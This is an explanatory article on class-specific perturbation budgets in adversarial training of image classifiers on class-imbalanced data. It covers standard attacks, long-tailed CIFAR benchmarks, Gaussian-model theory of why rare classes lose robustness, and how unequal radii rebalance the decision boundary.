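# Class-specific perturbation budgets for adversarial robustness under class imbalance

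## What is a class-specific perturbation budget?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and trucks. Adversarial training makes a classifier more resistant to small malicious changes to its inputs by training it on inputs that contain such changes, normally up to one fixed size. A class-specific perturbation budget sets a separate maximum size for each class, so that training can, for example, distort images of trucks more than images of cats. Much of the interest in the idea comes from data in which some classes are rare, because models adversarially trained on such data tend to resist attacks on the common classes fairly well and attacks on the rare ones badly.

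An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough for the model to get it wrong. What a person would notice is hard to define, so researchers use a distance in its place. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, give the usual definition. For an input x whose correct class is y, a changed input x′ is an adversarial example if

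‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and the class with the model's highest score for x′ is not y.

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation, written ‖·‖∞, is the largest change it makes to any single number in the input. The perturbation radius ε, which many papers call the budget, is the limit on that change. An image is a grid of colour values from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 (on a scale where the values run from 0 to 1) lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps. The norm is a crude stand-in for human sight, as Zhang and Evans concede, but it is easy to compute with.

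### Adversarial training and the attacks that test it

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is the perturbation, and L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the perturbation within the radius that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum represents the trainer, who looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Training alternates between the two by perturbing a batch of images against the current model and then taking an ordinary training step on the perturbed images.

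For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it in a few steps:

1. Start from a random point within the radius of the original image.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each colour value.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and return to step 2.

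In symbols, one round is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), where α is the step size and Π is the pulling back.

Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The network had a natural accuracy (its accuracy with no attack) of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classified correctly under attack, fell as the attack grew stronger, from 56.1% against a single-step attack to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

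A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack might lower it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss shrinks to zero and gives PGD no direction to step in, so the model looks robust when it isn't. Their AutoAttack ensemble combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a different loss, and two attacks of other kinds. One of these, Square Attack, uses no gradients. They ran the ensemble on more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13 models. Papers on class-specific radii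 mostly report twenty-step PGD and add AutoAttack as a check.

They also apply their methods on top of several base forms of adversarial training. Besides the plain version, two names recur.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) bases its method, TRADES, on splitting the error under attack into natural error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The TRADES loss has a term for each kind of error. The ordinary loss on the clean image corresponds to natural error, and a penalty on any difference between the model's predictions for the clean and perturbed images corresponds to boundary error. A coefficient sets the balance between the two terms.

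*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) introduces adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs both the model's inputs and its weights in directions that increase the loss, and trains the model to perform well despite both. AWP aims to narrow the gap between robustness on training images and on new ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, robustness was 84% on training images and 43% on new ones.

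### Long-tailed data

All of those CIFAR-10 results come from balanced data, with 5,000 training images in every class. Real-world data are seldom balanced. The imbalance ratio, K, is the number of images in the most common class divided by the number in the rarest. It is about 59 for DermaMNIST, a set of 10,015 skin-lesion images in seven diagnostic categories, on which *TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests its defence. It is 500 for iNaturalist 2018, a collection of wildlife photographs covering 8,142 species. Researchers call such data long-tailed, meaning that they have a few common "head" classes and many "tail" classes with few examples each.

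Class imbalance does harm even without an attacker. In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019), Cao, Wei and colleagues removed 90% of the negative reviews from the training half of a balanced set of film reviews and trained a classifier in the ordinary way. It misclassified 2.86% of positive reviews and 70.78% of negative ones. On reviews with the training set's ten-to-one mix, its overall error rate would be only about 9%, so it might well seem like a good classifier.

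For controlled experiments, researchers cut a balanced data set down. The recipe goes back to *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019), by Cui, Jia and colleagues, who shrank the training classes of CIFAR along an exponential curve and left the test set alone. With C classes in order from most to least common, class i keeps

nᵢ = n_max · K^(−i/(C−1)), for i = 0, …, C−1

training images. The first class keeps all n_max of its images and the last keeps n_max/K. For CIFAR-10 at K = 50, the most usual setting in this literature, each class has about 65% as many images as the one before. With the classes in the data set's own order, the counts are:

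| Plane | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,237 | 2,096 | 1,357 | 879 | 569 | 368 | 239 | 154 | 100 |

About 14,000 of the original 50,000 images remain, and planes and cars make up 59% of them. The test set still has 1,000 images of each class. CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes, and TinyImageNet usually get a milder K = 10.

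Because the construction makes trucks the rarest class and planes the most common, it mixes up any difference in how hard the two are to recognise with the difference in their numbers. Wang and colleagues found that cats were among the weakest classes although they are far from the rarest, and they criticise methods that look for weak classes by counting examples.

### One radius for each class

With a class-specific budget the min-max problem keeps its shape, and only the limit on the perturbation changes:

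min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_y of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

When training reaches a picture of a truck, PGD searches within ε_truck; for a picture of a plane it searches within ε_plane. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which all the ε_y are equal. It helps to write the average out class by class:

Σ_y P(y) · E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_y of L(θ, x + δ, y) | class y ]

P(y) is the share of class y in the training data. In the CIFAR-10 example it is 36% for planes and 0.7% for trucks, so lowering the loss on trucks reduces the overall objective very little. A well-known response to imbalance is to change the weights P(y). A class-specific radius keeps the weights and changes the losses they multiply. A larger ε_y makes the examples of class y harder and raises their loss, so training puts more emphasis on that class. In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026)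 use this objective in RobustLT, a method that computes the radii from class counts, and analyse its effect in a simple model with two Gaussian classes.

The phrase "a radius for each class" can mean two rather different things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

A class-specific perturbation budget can be a training setting. The training procedure then uses the radius ε_y only to generate adversarial examples, when the correct label of every image is known. The trained model takes an image and returns a class without using a radius, and an evaluator can attack it at any radius. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on RobustLT, the test radius is 8/255 for every class, regardless of the training radii. Someone who trained on trucks at 12/255, for example, would be testing whether this improves results at 8/255, not claiming that the model withstands attacks of 12/255 on trucks.

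A class-specific budget can instead describe the threat, because attacks on some classes do more damage or because attackers have more room to alter inputs of some classes. Malware writers want their programs to look harmless, while hardly anyone wants to make a harmless program look malicious. If attackers can alter inputs of one class more than another, the test radius should also differ between classes, and results at a uniform 8/255 are weak evidence of how well a defence would do.

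Zhang and Evans's work on cost-sensitive robustness belongs with this second meaning, although it keeps a single ε for all classes. They use a cost matrix whose entry C_jj′ is the harm done when an attacker makes an input of class j pass for class j′, with zero for confusions that do no harm. Their training loss adds to the ordinary classification loss a penalty for each confusion that the model cannot provably rule out within ε, in proportion to its cost. The matrix can therefore distinguish between errors on the same class. Mistaking a cancerous lesion for a benign one may be much more harmful than mistaking it for a different cancer, but a radius attached to the class "cancerous" treats both errors alike. However, a cost matrix cannot represent an attacker who can make larger changes to inputs of some classes than to others.

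Nearly all the experiments on class-specific radii for imbalanced data concern the first meaning, in which the radius varies by class in training but is the same for every class in testing. They can show whether unequal radii are useful in training. Whether some classes deserve more protection than others depends on what the classifier is for, so these experiments can't answer that question.

### Why average accuracy hides the problem

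Overall robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes, even on a balanced test set, where each class has equal weight. In *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a residual network, a common type of image model, with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at K = 50. Under twenty-step PGD at 8/255, its overall robust accuracy was 26.28%. On the tail, which in these benchmarks means the 80% of classes with the fewest training images, it was 13.19%. These figures imply about 79% for the remaining two classes, planes and cars, so the model was robust on two classes and had almost no robustness on most of the others. The average would have been more misleading, at around 50%, if the test images had come in the training proportions.

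As Zhang and colleagues point out in the RobustLT paper, an attacker can ignore those proportions and target the rare classes, and a defence that works on planes is then no use. This is the main reason to report tail robust accuracy next to the overall figure. The two can also move in opposite directions, so the overall figure alone can make a component that helps the rare classes look harmful. When Zhao and colleagues removed one component from their own method, overall robust accuracy rose from 34.92% to 35.41% while tail robust accuracy fell from 27.06% to 24.61%.

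Plain accuracy is even worse when the test set is also imbalanced. For this case, Wang and colleagues propose balanced robustness, which is the unweighted mean of the robust accuracies of the individual classes. It equals ordinary robust accuracy on a balanced test set, so it matters mainly for imbalanced data such as DermaMNIST. It probably also matters for their CIFAR-10 results, because their accuracies for trucks are all whole percentages. This suggests that their test set has only 100 trucks and was cut down along the same curve as the training set.

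Even a tail average can hide a class that has failed completely. At the mild ratio of K = 10, Wang and colleagues found that TRADES had a balanced robustness of 20.23% under twenty-step PGD, but classified only 3.87% of ships and 4% of trucks correctly under the attack. Worst-class robust accuracy, which is the robust accuracy of the lowest-scoring class, reveals such failures. It is also the most natural measure for balanced data, where no class is rare but some are much harder than others. However, it is noisy because it depends on the test images of a single class. If the test set held 100 trucks, 4% is four images. CIFAR-100 also has only 100 test images per class, so a difference of two or three points in the worst class may be due to chance.

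## Why does a single radius leave rare classes less protected?

Rare classes contribute little to the average loss, which puts them at a disadvantage in any kind of training. Adversarial training with a single radius adds to this disadvantage. The reason is easiest to see in a model with two classes and a straight boundary, where the best classifier has an exact formula.

### The two-class Gaussian model

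Suppose that examples of the majority class (y = +1) scatter around a point θ and examples of the minority class (y = −1) around the opposite point −θ, with the same spread in every direction:

x given y ~ N(yθ, σ²I), with P(y = +1) = K · P(y = −1)

N is the normal (Gaussian) distribution, σ is its standard deviation in each coordinate, I is the identity matrix, and K is the imbalance ratio. A linear classifier predicts sign(⟨w,x⟩ + b), where ⟨w,x⟩ is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and b is the intercept. Rescaling w and b together doesn't change any prediction, so we can set the length ‖w‖₂ to 1. The boundary then lies a distance b from the midpoint between the classes, and a positive b puts it on the minority class's side.

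The worst an attacker can do within an ℓ∞ radius ε is to move every coordinate by ε against its weight. This lowers y(⟨w,x⟩ + b), the example's distance from the boundary on the correct side, by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The loss of distance is the same for every input, so the attack simply shifts the whole class towards the boundary. Before the attack y⟨w,x⟩ has mean ⟨w,θ⟩ and standard deviation σ. After it, the mean is the reduced margin M_y = ⟨w,θ⟩ − ε_y‖w‖₁, and the error of class y under attack is

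P( y⟨w,x⟩ + yb − ε_y‖w‖₁ < 0 ) = Φ( (−yb − M_y)/σ )

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

With a single radius, both classes have the same reduced margin, M₊ = M₋ = M. The majority's error is Φ((−b − M)/σ) and the minority's is Φ((b − M)/σ), so the minority has the higher error exactly when b is positive. Zhang and colleagues state this as a lemma in the RobustLT paper, and it holds for both natural error and error under attack.

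Which b does training aim for? The overall risk weights the two errors K to 1. At its minimum, a small shift of the boundary towards the minority must save as many majority examples as it loses minority ones. With φ for the bell-shaped density of the standard normal distribution, this condition is

K · φ((b + M)/σ) = φ((b − M)/σ)

Taking logarithms gives ln K = [(b + M)² − (b − M)²]/(2σ²) = 2bM/σ², and so

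b = σ² ln K / (2M)

If K = 1, then b = 0 at every radius, and the attack affects both classes equally. If K > 1, b is positive and grows as M shrinks. A larger radius shrinks M, so it pushes the boundary further into the minority class. This happens because an example's position is weaker evidence of its class when the attack brings the two classes closer together. At a distance t from the midpoint on the minority's side, the evidence for the minority is 2Mt/σ² on a log scale, and it has to outweigh ln K, the majority's advantage from being more common. When M is small, it does so only far from the midpoint. If the radius is so large that M falls to zero or below, it never does, and the classifier with the lowest risk labels everything as majority.

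In a numerical example, inputs have four coordinates, each with mean +1 in the majority class and −1 in the minority class, with σ = 1 and K = 10. The best weights are all ½, so ⟨w,θ⟩ = 2 and ‖w‖₁ = 2. The table compares the best classifier for clean data with the best one for a radius of 0.5, both under attacks of radius 0.5.

| Best classifier for | b | Natural error, majority | Natural error, minority | Error under attack, majority | Error under attack, minority | Error under attack, overall |
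|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.58 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 5.8% | 33.6% | 8.3% |
| Radius 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.1% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 56.0% | 6.5% |

The second classifier has lower overall error under attack, which is the goal of adversarial training, but the whole gain comes from the majority. The minority is *less* robust than it was without adversarial training. At a radius of 0.75, the intercept reaches 2.3, which puts the boundary beyond the minority's mean, and the classifier gets 62% of minority examples wrong even without an attack.

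The example is no fluke. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, proved the same for any number n of coordinates with a common mean η > ε and unit variance. Under attack, the minority's errors with the two classifiers are

Φ( −√n(η − ε) + ln K/(2√n·η) ) for the best natural classifier

Φ( −√n(η − ε) + ln K/(2√n(η − ε)) ) for the best robust classifier

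Only the last term differs, and whenever K > 1 it is larger for the robust classifier.

### Is the straight boundary to blame?

A more flexible model doesn't avoid this problem for Gaussian classes, at least when the attacker's limit is on the ordinary Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the perturbation. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) proved in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that no classifier has a lower robust risk than the best linear one in this case. An attacker in effect expands the classifier's error region by ε in every direction. A half-space gains the least probability from this expansion of all regions that hold the same share of a Gaussian class, so a linear boundary helps the attacker least.

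With σ = 1 and ε < ‖θ‖₂, the best robust classifier is

sign( ⟨x,θ⟩ · (1 − ε/‖θ‖₂) + ½ ln K )

This classifier is also the best *non-robust* classifier for a more imbalanced data set, where ln K is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ε/‖θ‖₂). If the radius ε is half of ‖θ‖₂, the factor is 2, so an imbalance of 10 to 1 has the same effect as an imbalance of 100 to 1 would have in non-robust training.

Dobriban and colleagues were mainly interested in the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy. In their model, one classifier minimises both risks when the classes are balanced, but none does when they are imbalanced, and the conflict grows with the imbalance. Their example has a minority of 20%, class means one standard deviation from the midpoint, and a radius of half that distance. By their formula, this radius moves the boundary from 0.69 to 1.39 standard deviations into the minority's side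 and raises the minority's natural error from 38% to 65%. More data or a bigger network would not help, since the theorem covers every classifier. However, the theorem defines the best classifier as the one with the lowest *average* risk in the training proportions. It does not cover other training objectives, such as one that gives the two classes unequal radii.

### Direction and norm

In these examples, robust training moves the boundary without tilting it, because either the coordinates all have the same mean or the attacker's limit is in the ℓ2 norm. In general, it both moves and tilts the boundary. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) separates the two effects on natural accuracy for Gaussian classes with arbitrary means, a shared covariance matrix and any ℓp attack.

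A change in the direction of w raises the natural error of both classes, even on balanced data. The classifier has to put less weight on features that carry some information but that an attacker can easily overturn.

The other effect is that the norm of w shrinks, and this is the one that interacts with imbalance. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) gives the best robust classifier with w at its natural length instead of scaled to 1. In this form the intercept is ½ ln K whatever the radius, but the length of w depends on the radius and equals M/σ² in the model with equal spread in all directions. Because the intercept is fixed, a shorter w puts the boundary further from the midpoint. The distance is ½ ln K divided by M/σ², which is again σ² ln K/(2M). Hu and colleagues show that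 this shrinkage always raises the minority's natural error and lowers the majority's. The gap it adds between the classes keeps growing with K, as long as the minority's error stays below one half.

One of their examples shows how unequal the two effects can be. It has 4 strong features with mean 1 and 48 weak ones with mean 0.5, unit variance, a radius of 0.75, and K = e² ≈ 7.4. The attacker can flip the sign of a weak feature's mean but not a strong one's, so the best robust classifier ignores the weak features. The best natural classifier has an error below 0.1% on both classes. The robust classifier's natural error is also below 0.1% on the majority, but it is 50% on the minority. If the classes were balanced, losing the weak features would raise both errors to only about 2.3%, so the ln K term accounts for nearly all of the minority's 50%.

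Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues also found that a slight imbalance can raise the overall natural error of the best robust classifier. In ordinary classification, a known imbalance makes the task easier on average, because guessing the majority class is right more often. The condition for the increase, in the notation used here, is ⟨w,θ⟩ > 2M, which means that the attack removes more than half of the classes' mean distance from the midpoint. The four-coordinate example meets this condition at a radius of 0.75. Going from K = 1 to K = 2 then raises the robust classifier's natural error from 2.3% to 3.4%, while the best natural classifier's error falls from 2.3% to 2.1%.

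The theorem that a larger radius hurts the minority class holds for Gaussian data but not in general, because it depends on the tails of the distribution. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that being far from the midpoint is only weak evidence of an example's class. When K is large enough, the best natural and the best robust classifier both label everything as majority, so robustness doesn't change the gap. When the class means are far enough apart, robustness narrows the gap.

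### What happens in trained models

Hu and colleagues also trained classifiers with and without adversarial training at imbalance ratios of 2, 5 and 10, using a synthetic Gaussian mixture, MNIST digits, and cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. Adversarial training widened the gap in natural accuracy at every ratio on all three datasets. With linear classifiers on the Gaussian data and the digits, it widened the gap more at higher ratios, as the theory predicts. With a small network on CIFAR-10, the extra gap instead shrank to almost nothing at ratios of 5 and 10.

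Cho and colleagues ran the closest test of the theory for robust accuracy in larger networks. They trained models on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at several imbalance ratios and attacked them with PGD at 2/255. The adversarially trained models were more robust overall, but the naturally trained models did better on the tail, as in the table above. This reversal could not appear at the usual radius of 8/255, where naturally trained networks get practically every image wrong, whatever its class. The result is good support for the mechanism, but it does not show that ordinary training is a defence for rare classes.

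At a radius of 8/255 and K = 50, Cho and colleagues' plain adversarially trained network correctly classified 29.3% of all test images under twenty-step PGD, but only 1.0% of trucks, the rarest class. Adding AWP raised overall accuracy to 32.4%, while accuracy on trucks fell to 0.2%. With 1,000 trucks in the test set, that is a drop from ten correct images to two, which is too small to show that AWP harms trucks. But it does show that a method that works better on balanced data can fail to improve accuracy on the rarest class.

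A shortage of data could also explain such figures. The Gaussian formulas assume unlimited data, so only the *proportions* of the classes matter. A real network trained on just 100 different trucks may fail on new ones because it has learned too little about trucks, wherever the boundary lies. Cho and colleagues built a balanced training set from long-tailed CIFAR-100 by repeating images of rare classes and leaving out images of common ones, which adds no new information about the rare classes. Plain adversarial training on this set reached a robust accuracy of 14.1% on the ten rarest classes, compared with 7.7% on the original data. Overall robust accuracy fell from 17.3% to 14.9%. The comparison isn't clean, because the two runs also differed in length and batch size. Still, proportions seem to account for a good part of the weakness of rare classes, though surely not all of it.

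### Rare classes and hard classes

Robustness also differs between classes when none of them is rare. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained networks on the full, balanced CIFAR-10. With natural training, the error was 11.3% on cats and 1.8% on cars. Adversarial training raised these errors to 34.8% and 6.1%. Under attack at 8/255, the adversarially trained network misclassified 82.7% of cats and 34.3% of cars.

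Their explanation uses another two-class Gaussian model, in which the classes are equally common but one has a larger standard deviation. At the boundary where both classes have the same error, the compact class is denser, so moving the boundary slightly towards the spread-out class corrects more errors than it introduces. The best natural classifier therefore has a higher error on the spread-out class. An attack brings the two means closer together, and Xu and colleagues prove that this moves the best boundary further in the same direction, which raises the natural error of the spread-out class and lowers that of the compact class. The disparity again comes from the intercept, but here the cause is a difference in spread, which class counts do not measure.

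The size of the common radius matters in this case too. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained networks on balanced CIFAR-10 at radii from 4/255 to 16/255 and tested them all at the same, unusually large radii. These are the robust accuracies of one of their networks under a single-step attack at 16/255:

| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | All ten classes |
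|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

The variance of robust accuracy across the ten classes roughly tripled between the first row and the last. Ma and colleagues measure unfairness by this variance, which is a little risky, because accuracies that are all close to zero can't vary much and the variance may grow simply because the model improves. The drops for cats and deer are better evidence. Both classes were less robust at the test radius after training at that radius than after training at a quarter of it.

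Rarity and difficulty can both lower a class's accuracy under attack, but results on balanced data sometimes show which is responsible. Xu and colleagues' network, trained on balanced data, classified 59% of ships correctly under attack, so ships aren't a hard class. In the TRADES result on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at K = 10, where ships are the second-rarest class, the figure was under 4%. The training methods differ, but rarity is the obvious explanation for most of a drop that large. Accuracy on cats is already low with balanced data, so class counts explain much less of their weakness.

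### More than two classes

Zhang and colleagues connect the two-class model to real data sets with an identity. Let R(yᵢ) be the robust risk of class i, meaning its average loss under attack. Let R be the overall risk in the training proportions, R̄ the risk with all C classes weighted equally, and y₁ the most common class. Then

R̄ − R = Σᵢ₌₂…C (1/C − P(yᵢ)) · (R(yᵢ) − R(y₁))

The left-hand side is the skew of the training objective, defined as the difference between the risk we want to reduce and the risk that training reduces. It equals the sum of (1/C − P(yᵢ)) · R(yᵢ) over all classes. The coefficients add up to zero, so subtracting R(y₁) from every risk leaves the sum unchanged and makes the first term zero. Each remaining term then contains the difference between one class's risk and that of the most common class, y₁.

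In long-tailed CIFAR-10 at K = 50, trucks have a factor of 0.1 − 0.007 = 0.093. If we measure risk by the error rate, and the error under attack is 60 percentage points higher on trucks than on planes, trucks add 5.6 points to the skew. Cars, which make up 23% of the training images, have a factor of −0.13, so a high error on cars makes the skew smaller. If all classes are equally robust, the skew is zero.

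Zhang and colleagues conclude that the multi-class problem breaks up into two-class problems, and they analyse the Gaussian model for this reason. The link between the multi-class problem and that model is weaker than it may seem. The identity holds for any classifier and any cause of unequal risks, so a class that is both hard and rare enters the sum in the same way as one that is only rare. The identity also splits up the risks of a given model, whereas the formula for b describes the best model for two classes. With more classes, the boundaries depend on one another, and moving one changes several risks at once.

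Dobriban and colleagues show that, with a single radius, the best robust classifier can ignore a rare class entirely. They place three Gaussian classes along a line and look for the best robust classifier with two parallel boundaries, so that the middle class gets the strip between them. If this strip is no wider than 2ε, an attacker can push every example out of it, so it only takes room from the neighbouring classes and is better removed. As the middle class becomes rarer, the best strip therefore stays wider than 2ε until it disappears in a single jump, after which the classifier never predicts that class. Ignoring the middle class can reduce robust risk even when the class is not very rare. In one illustration it has 30% of the data and its neighbours 35% each, and a classifier that never predicts it has a lower robust risk than the best natural classifier.

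## How do unequal radii move the boundary of a linear classifier?

With a single radius, the best intercept in the two-class Gaussian model is b = σ² ln K/(2M), which puts the boundary on the minority's side of the midpoint. Training with a larger radius for the minority than for the majority moves the boundary back, and the right pair of radii returns it to the midpoint. Both classes then have the same error under any attack that uses one radius for both. Overall error is higher, however, because the shift increases error on the majority, which has more examples.

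### The best intercept for fixed weights

Keep the weights w fixed, with length 1, and let the two training radii differ, so that the reduced margins M_y = ⟨w,θ⟩ − ε_y‖w‖₁ differ too. The derivation follows the same steps as with one radius:

1. With M₊ and M₋ in place of the common margin M, the condition for the best b becomes K · φ((b + M₊)/σ) = φ((b − M₋)/σ).
2. Taking logarithms gives 2σ² ln K = (b + M₊)² − (b − M₋)².
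3. The right-hand side is a difference of two squares and factorises into (M₊ + M₋)(2b + M₊ − M₋).

Solving for b gives

b = σ² ln K / (M₊ + M₋) − (M₊ − M₋)/2

If the radii are equal, the subtracted term is zero and the formula reduces to the single-radius one. Zhang and colleagues derive the same intercept, written as one fraction, as a step toward their balancing theorem.

The formula is easiest to understand if we project each point x to ⟨w,x⟩, which puts the boundary at −b. The training attacks push the majority's mean down to M₊ and the minority's mean up to −M₋. Training therefore has to separate two bell curves whose means are M₊ + M₋ apart, with their midpoint at (M₊ − M₋)/2.

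The subtracted part of the formula is this midpoint. Since M₊ − M₋ = (ε₋ − ε₊)‖w‖₁, giving the minority a larger radius directly shifts the midpoint into the majority's side by half the difference in radii, times ‖w‖₁.

The ln K term reflects the class frequencies and moves the boundary towards the minority. It is inversely proportional to the distance between the attacked means, so it grows when either radius grows. A larger minority radius therefore has two opposite effects on the boundary, because it shifts the midpoint in the minority's favour but also increases the ln K term.

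Differentiating the formula shows which effect is stronger. If the minority's attack moves its mean a small distance t further than before, b changes by

t · ( −½ + σ² ln K/(M₊ + M₋)² )

so the minority benefits only while (M₊ + M₋)² is greater than 2σ² ln K. Reducing the majority's attack by the same distance changes b by

t · ( −½ − σ² ln K/(M₊ + M₋)² )

Here the two effects reinforce each other, so lowering the majority's radius is always the more effective way to move the boundary and never has the opposite effect.

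All this assumes that M₊ + M₋ is positive. If the two attacked means meet or cross, the best classifier assigns every example to the majority class, as it does when a single radius is too large.

### Radii that balance the two classes

The two classes have equal errors at every common test radius exactly when b = 0. Setting the formula to zero and multiplying out gives the balancing condition

M₊² − M₋² = 2σ² ln K

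For a given majority radius, the minority's reduced margin must therefore be M₋ = √(M₊² − 2σ² ln K), and its training radius must be

ε₋ = ( ⟨w,θ⟩ − √(M₊² − 2σ² ln K) ) / ‖w‖₁

This is Theorem 4.3 of the RobustLT paper in different symbols. Zhang and colleagues divide everything by ‖w‖₁ and write A for ⟨w,θ⟩/‖w‖₁, the radius at which an attack would wipe out a class's whole mean distance from the midpoint. In their form,

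ε₋ = A − √( (A − ε₊)² − 2σ² ln K/‖w‖₁² )

The theorem requires ε₊ to be small enough that the expression under the root is positive, which limits how much imbalance the radii can offset. The setting has strong features with mean μ₁ and weak features with a smaller mean μ₂, but they enter the theorem only through A and ‖w‖₁. The theorem covers a single training step. Given the weights from the previous step, it provides the radii for which the best intercept in the current step is zero.

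How far apart do the radii have to be? Factorising the balancing condition gives

(ε₋ − ε₊)‖w‖₁ = 2σ² ln K / (M₊ + M₋)

When the imbalance is mild, M₋ is close to M₊ and the gap grows roughly in proportion to ln K. As K rises, M₋ shrinks and the gap grows faster than ln K. Zhang and colleagues also give a simpler upper bound on the gap, σ√(2 ln K)/‖w‖₁, which does not depend on the margins. The bound is exact only in the extreme case where the attack moves the minority's mean to the midpoint, and it is loose when the imbalance is mild.

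### The same errors in Zhou, Yang and Wu's theorem

Zhou, Yang and Wu (2023), in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, had already worked out a version of this model in which all d features have the same mean η. The paper is mainly about mixing ordinary adversarial examples with ones perturbed to be easier, but its Theorem 2 covers ordinary attacks with unequal radii. It gives the natural errors of the best robust classifier. The notation looks quite different from the one used here:

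| Quantity | Here | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance ratio | K | V |
| Label of the majority class | +1 | −1 |
| Majority's training radius | ε₊ | ε |
| Minority's training radius | ε₋ | ρε |
| Mean distance from the midpoint, ⟨w,θ⟩ | ⟨w,θ⟩ | √d·η |
| Sum of absolute weights | ‖w‖₁ | √d |

Let Q stand for √d(η − (ε₊ + ε₋)/2)/σ, which the paper calls A. With the symbols converted, Theorem 2 gives these natural errors:

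Majority: Φ( −Q − ln K/(2Q) − √d·ε₊/σ )

Minority: Φ( −Q + ln K/(2Q) − √d·ε₋/σ )

The theorem's expressions for the two classes agree with the intercept formula. The distance between the attacked means is M₊ + M₋ = 2σQ. Substituting the best b gives b + M₊ = σQ + σ ln K/(2Q), the distance from the boundary to the attacked majority mean. Without the attack, the majority mean is further from the boundary by ε₊‖w‖₁ = √d·ε₊. Adding this and dividing by σ gives the theorem's expression for the majority, and the same steps with M₋ − b give the minority's.

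Leaving out the last term in each line gives the errors under the training attacks, Φ(−Q − ln K/(2Q)) for the majority and Φ(−Q + ln K/(2Q)) for the minority. These depend on the two radii only through their average, and the minority's error is always higher when K > 1. Equal error rates on the training attacks would therefore be the wrong target, since the minority still has the higher error during training even when the radii balance the classes perfectly at test time.

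Zhou and colleagues also state, as a corollary, that raising the minority's radius lowers the minority's errors and raises the majority's if K < exp(d(η − ε₊)²/(2σ²)), or M₊² > 2σ² ln K in the notation used here. When M₋ is positive, this condition implies that (M₊ + M₋)² > 2σ² ln K, which the derivative of b requires. The corollary also covers robust errors, but for the minority it holds only at a fixed test radius. If the minority is tested at its own training radius, its robust error rises as that radius grows.

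### A worked example

Suppose there are 16 features, each with mean +1 in the majority class and −1 in the minority class, and σ = 1. The best weights are all ¼, so ⟨w,θ⟩ = 4 and ‖w‖₁ = 4. If the majority's training radius is 0.25, the attack moves the majority's mean by ‖w‖₁ε₊ = 1, which leaves M₊ = 3.

For K = 10, the balancing condition gives M₋ = √(9 − 2 ln 10) = 2.10. The attack must therefore move the minority mean by ‖w‖₁ε₋ = 1.90 instead of 1, which corresponds to a radius of ε₋ = 0.48. The required shift is 1.24 for K = 2 and 2.92 for K = 50.

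The table shows the errors when both classes face the same test attack, with ‖w‖₁ε = 1. With balanced radii, b is zero, so both classes have an error of Φ(−3) = 0.135% for every K.

| K | Balancing ‖w‖₁ε₋ | Minority error, equal training radii | Majority error, equal training radii | Overall error, equal training radii | Error with balanced radii (each class and overall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
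| 2 | 1.24 | 0.196% | 0.092% | 0.127% | 0.135% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.445% | 0.036% | 0.073% | 0.135% |
| 50 | 2.92 | 0.944% | 0.013% | 0.031% | 0.135% |

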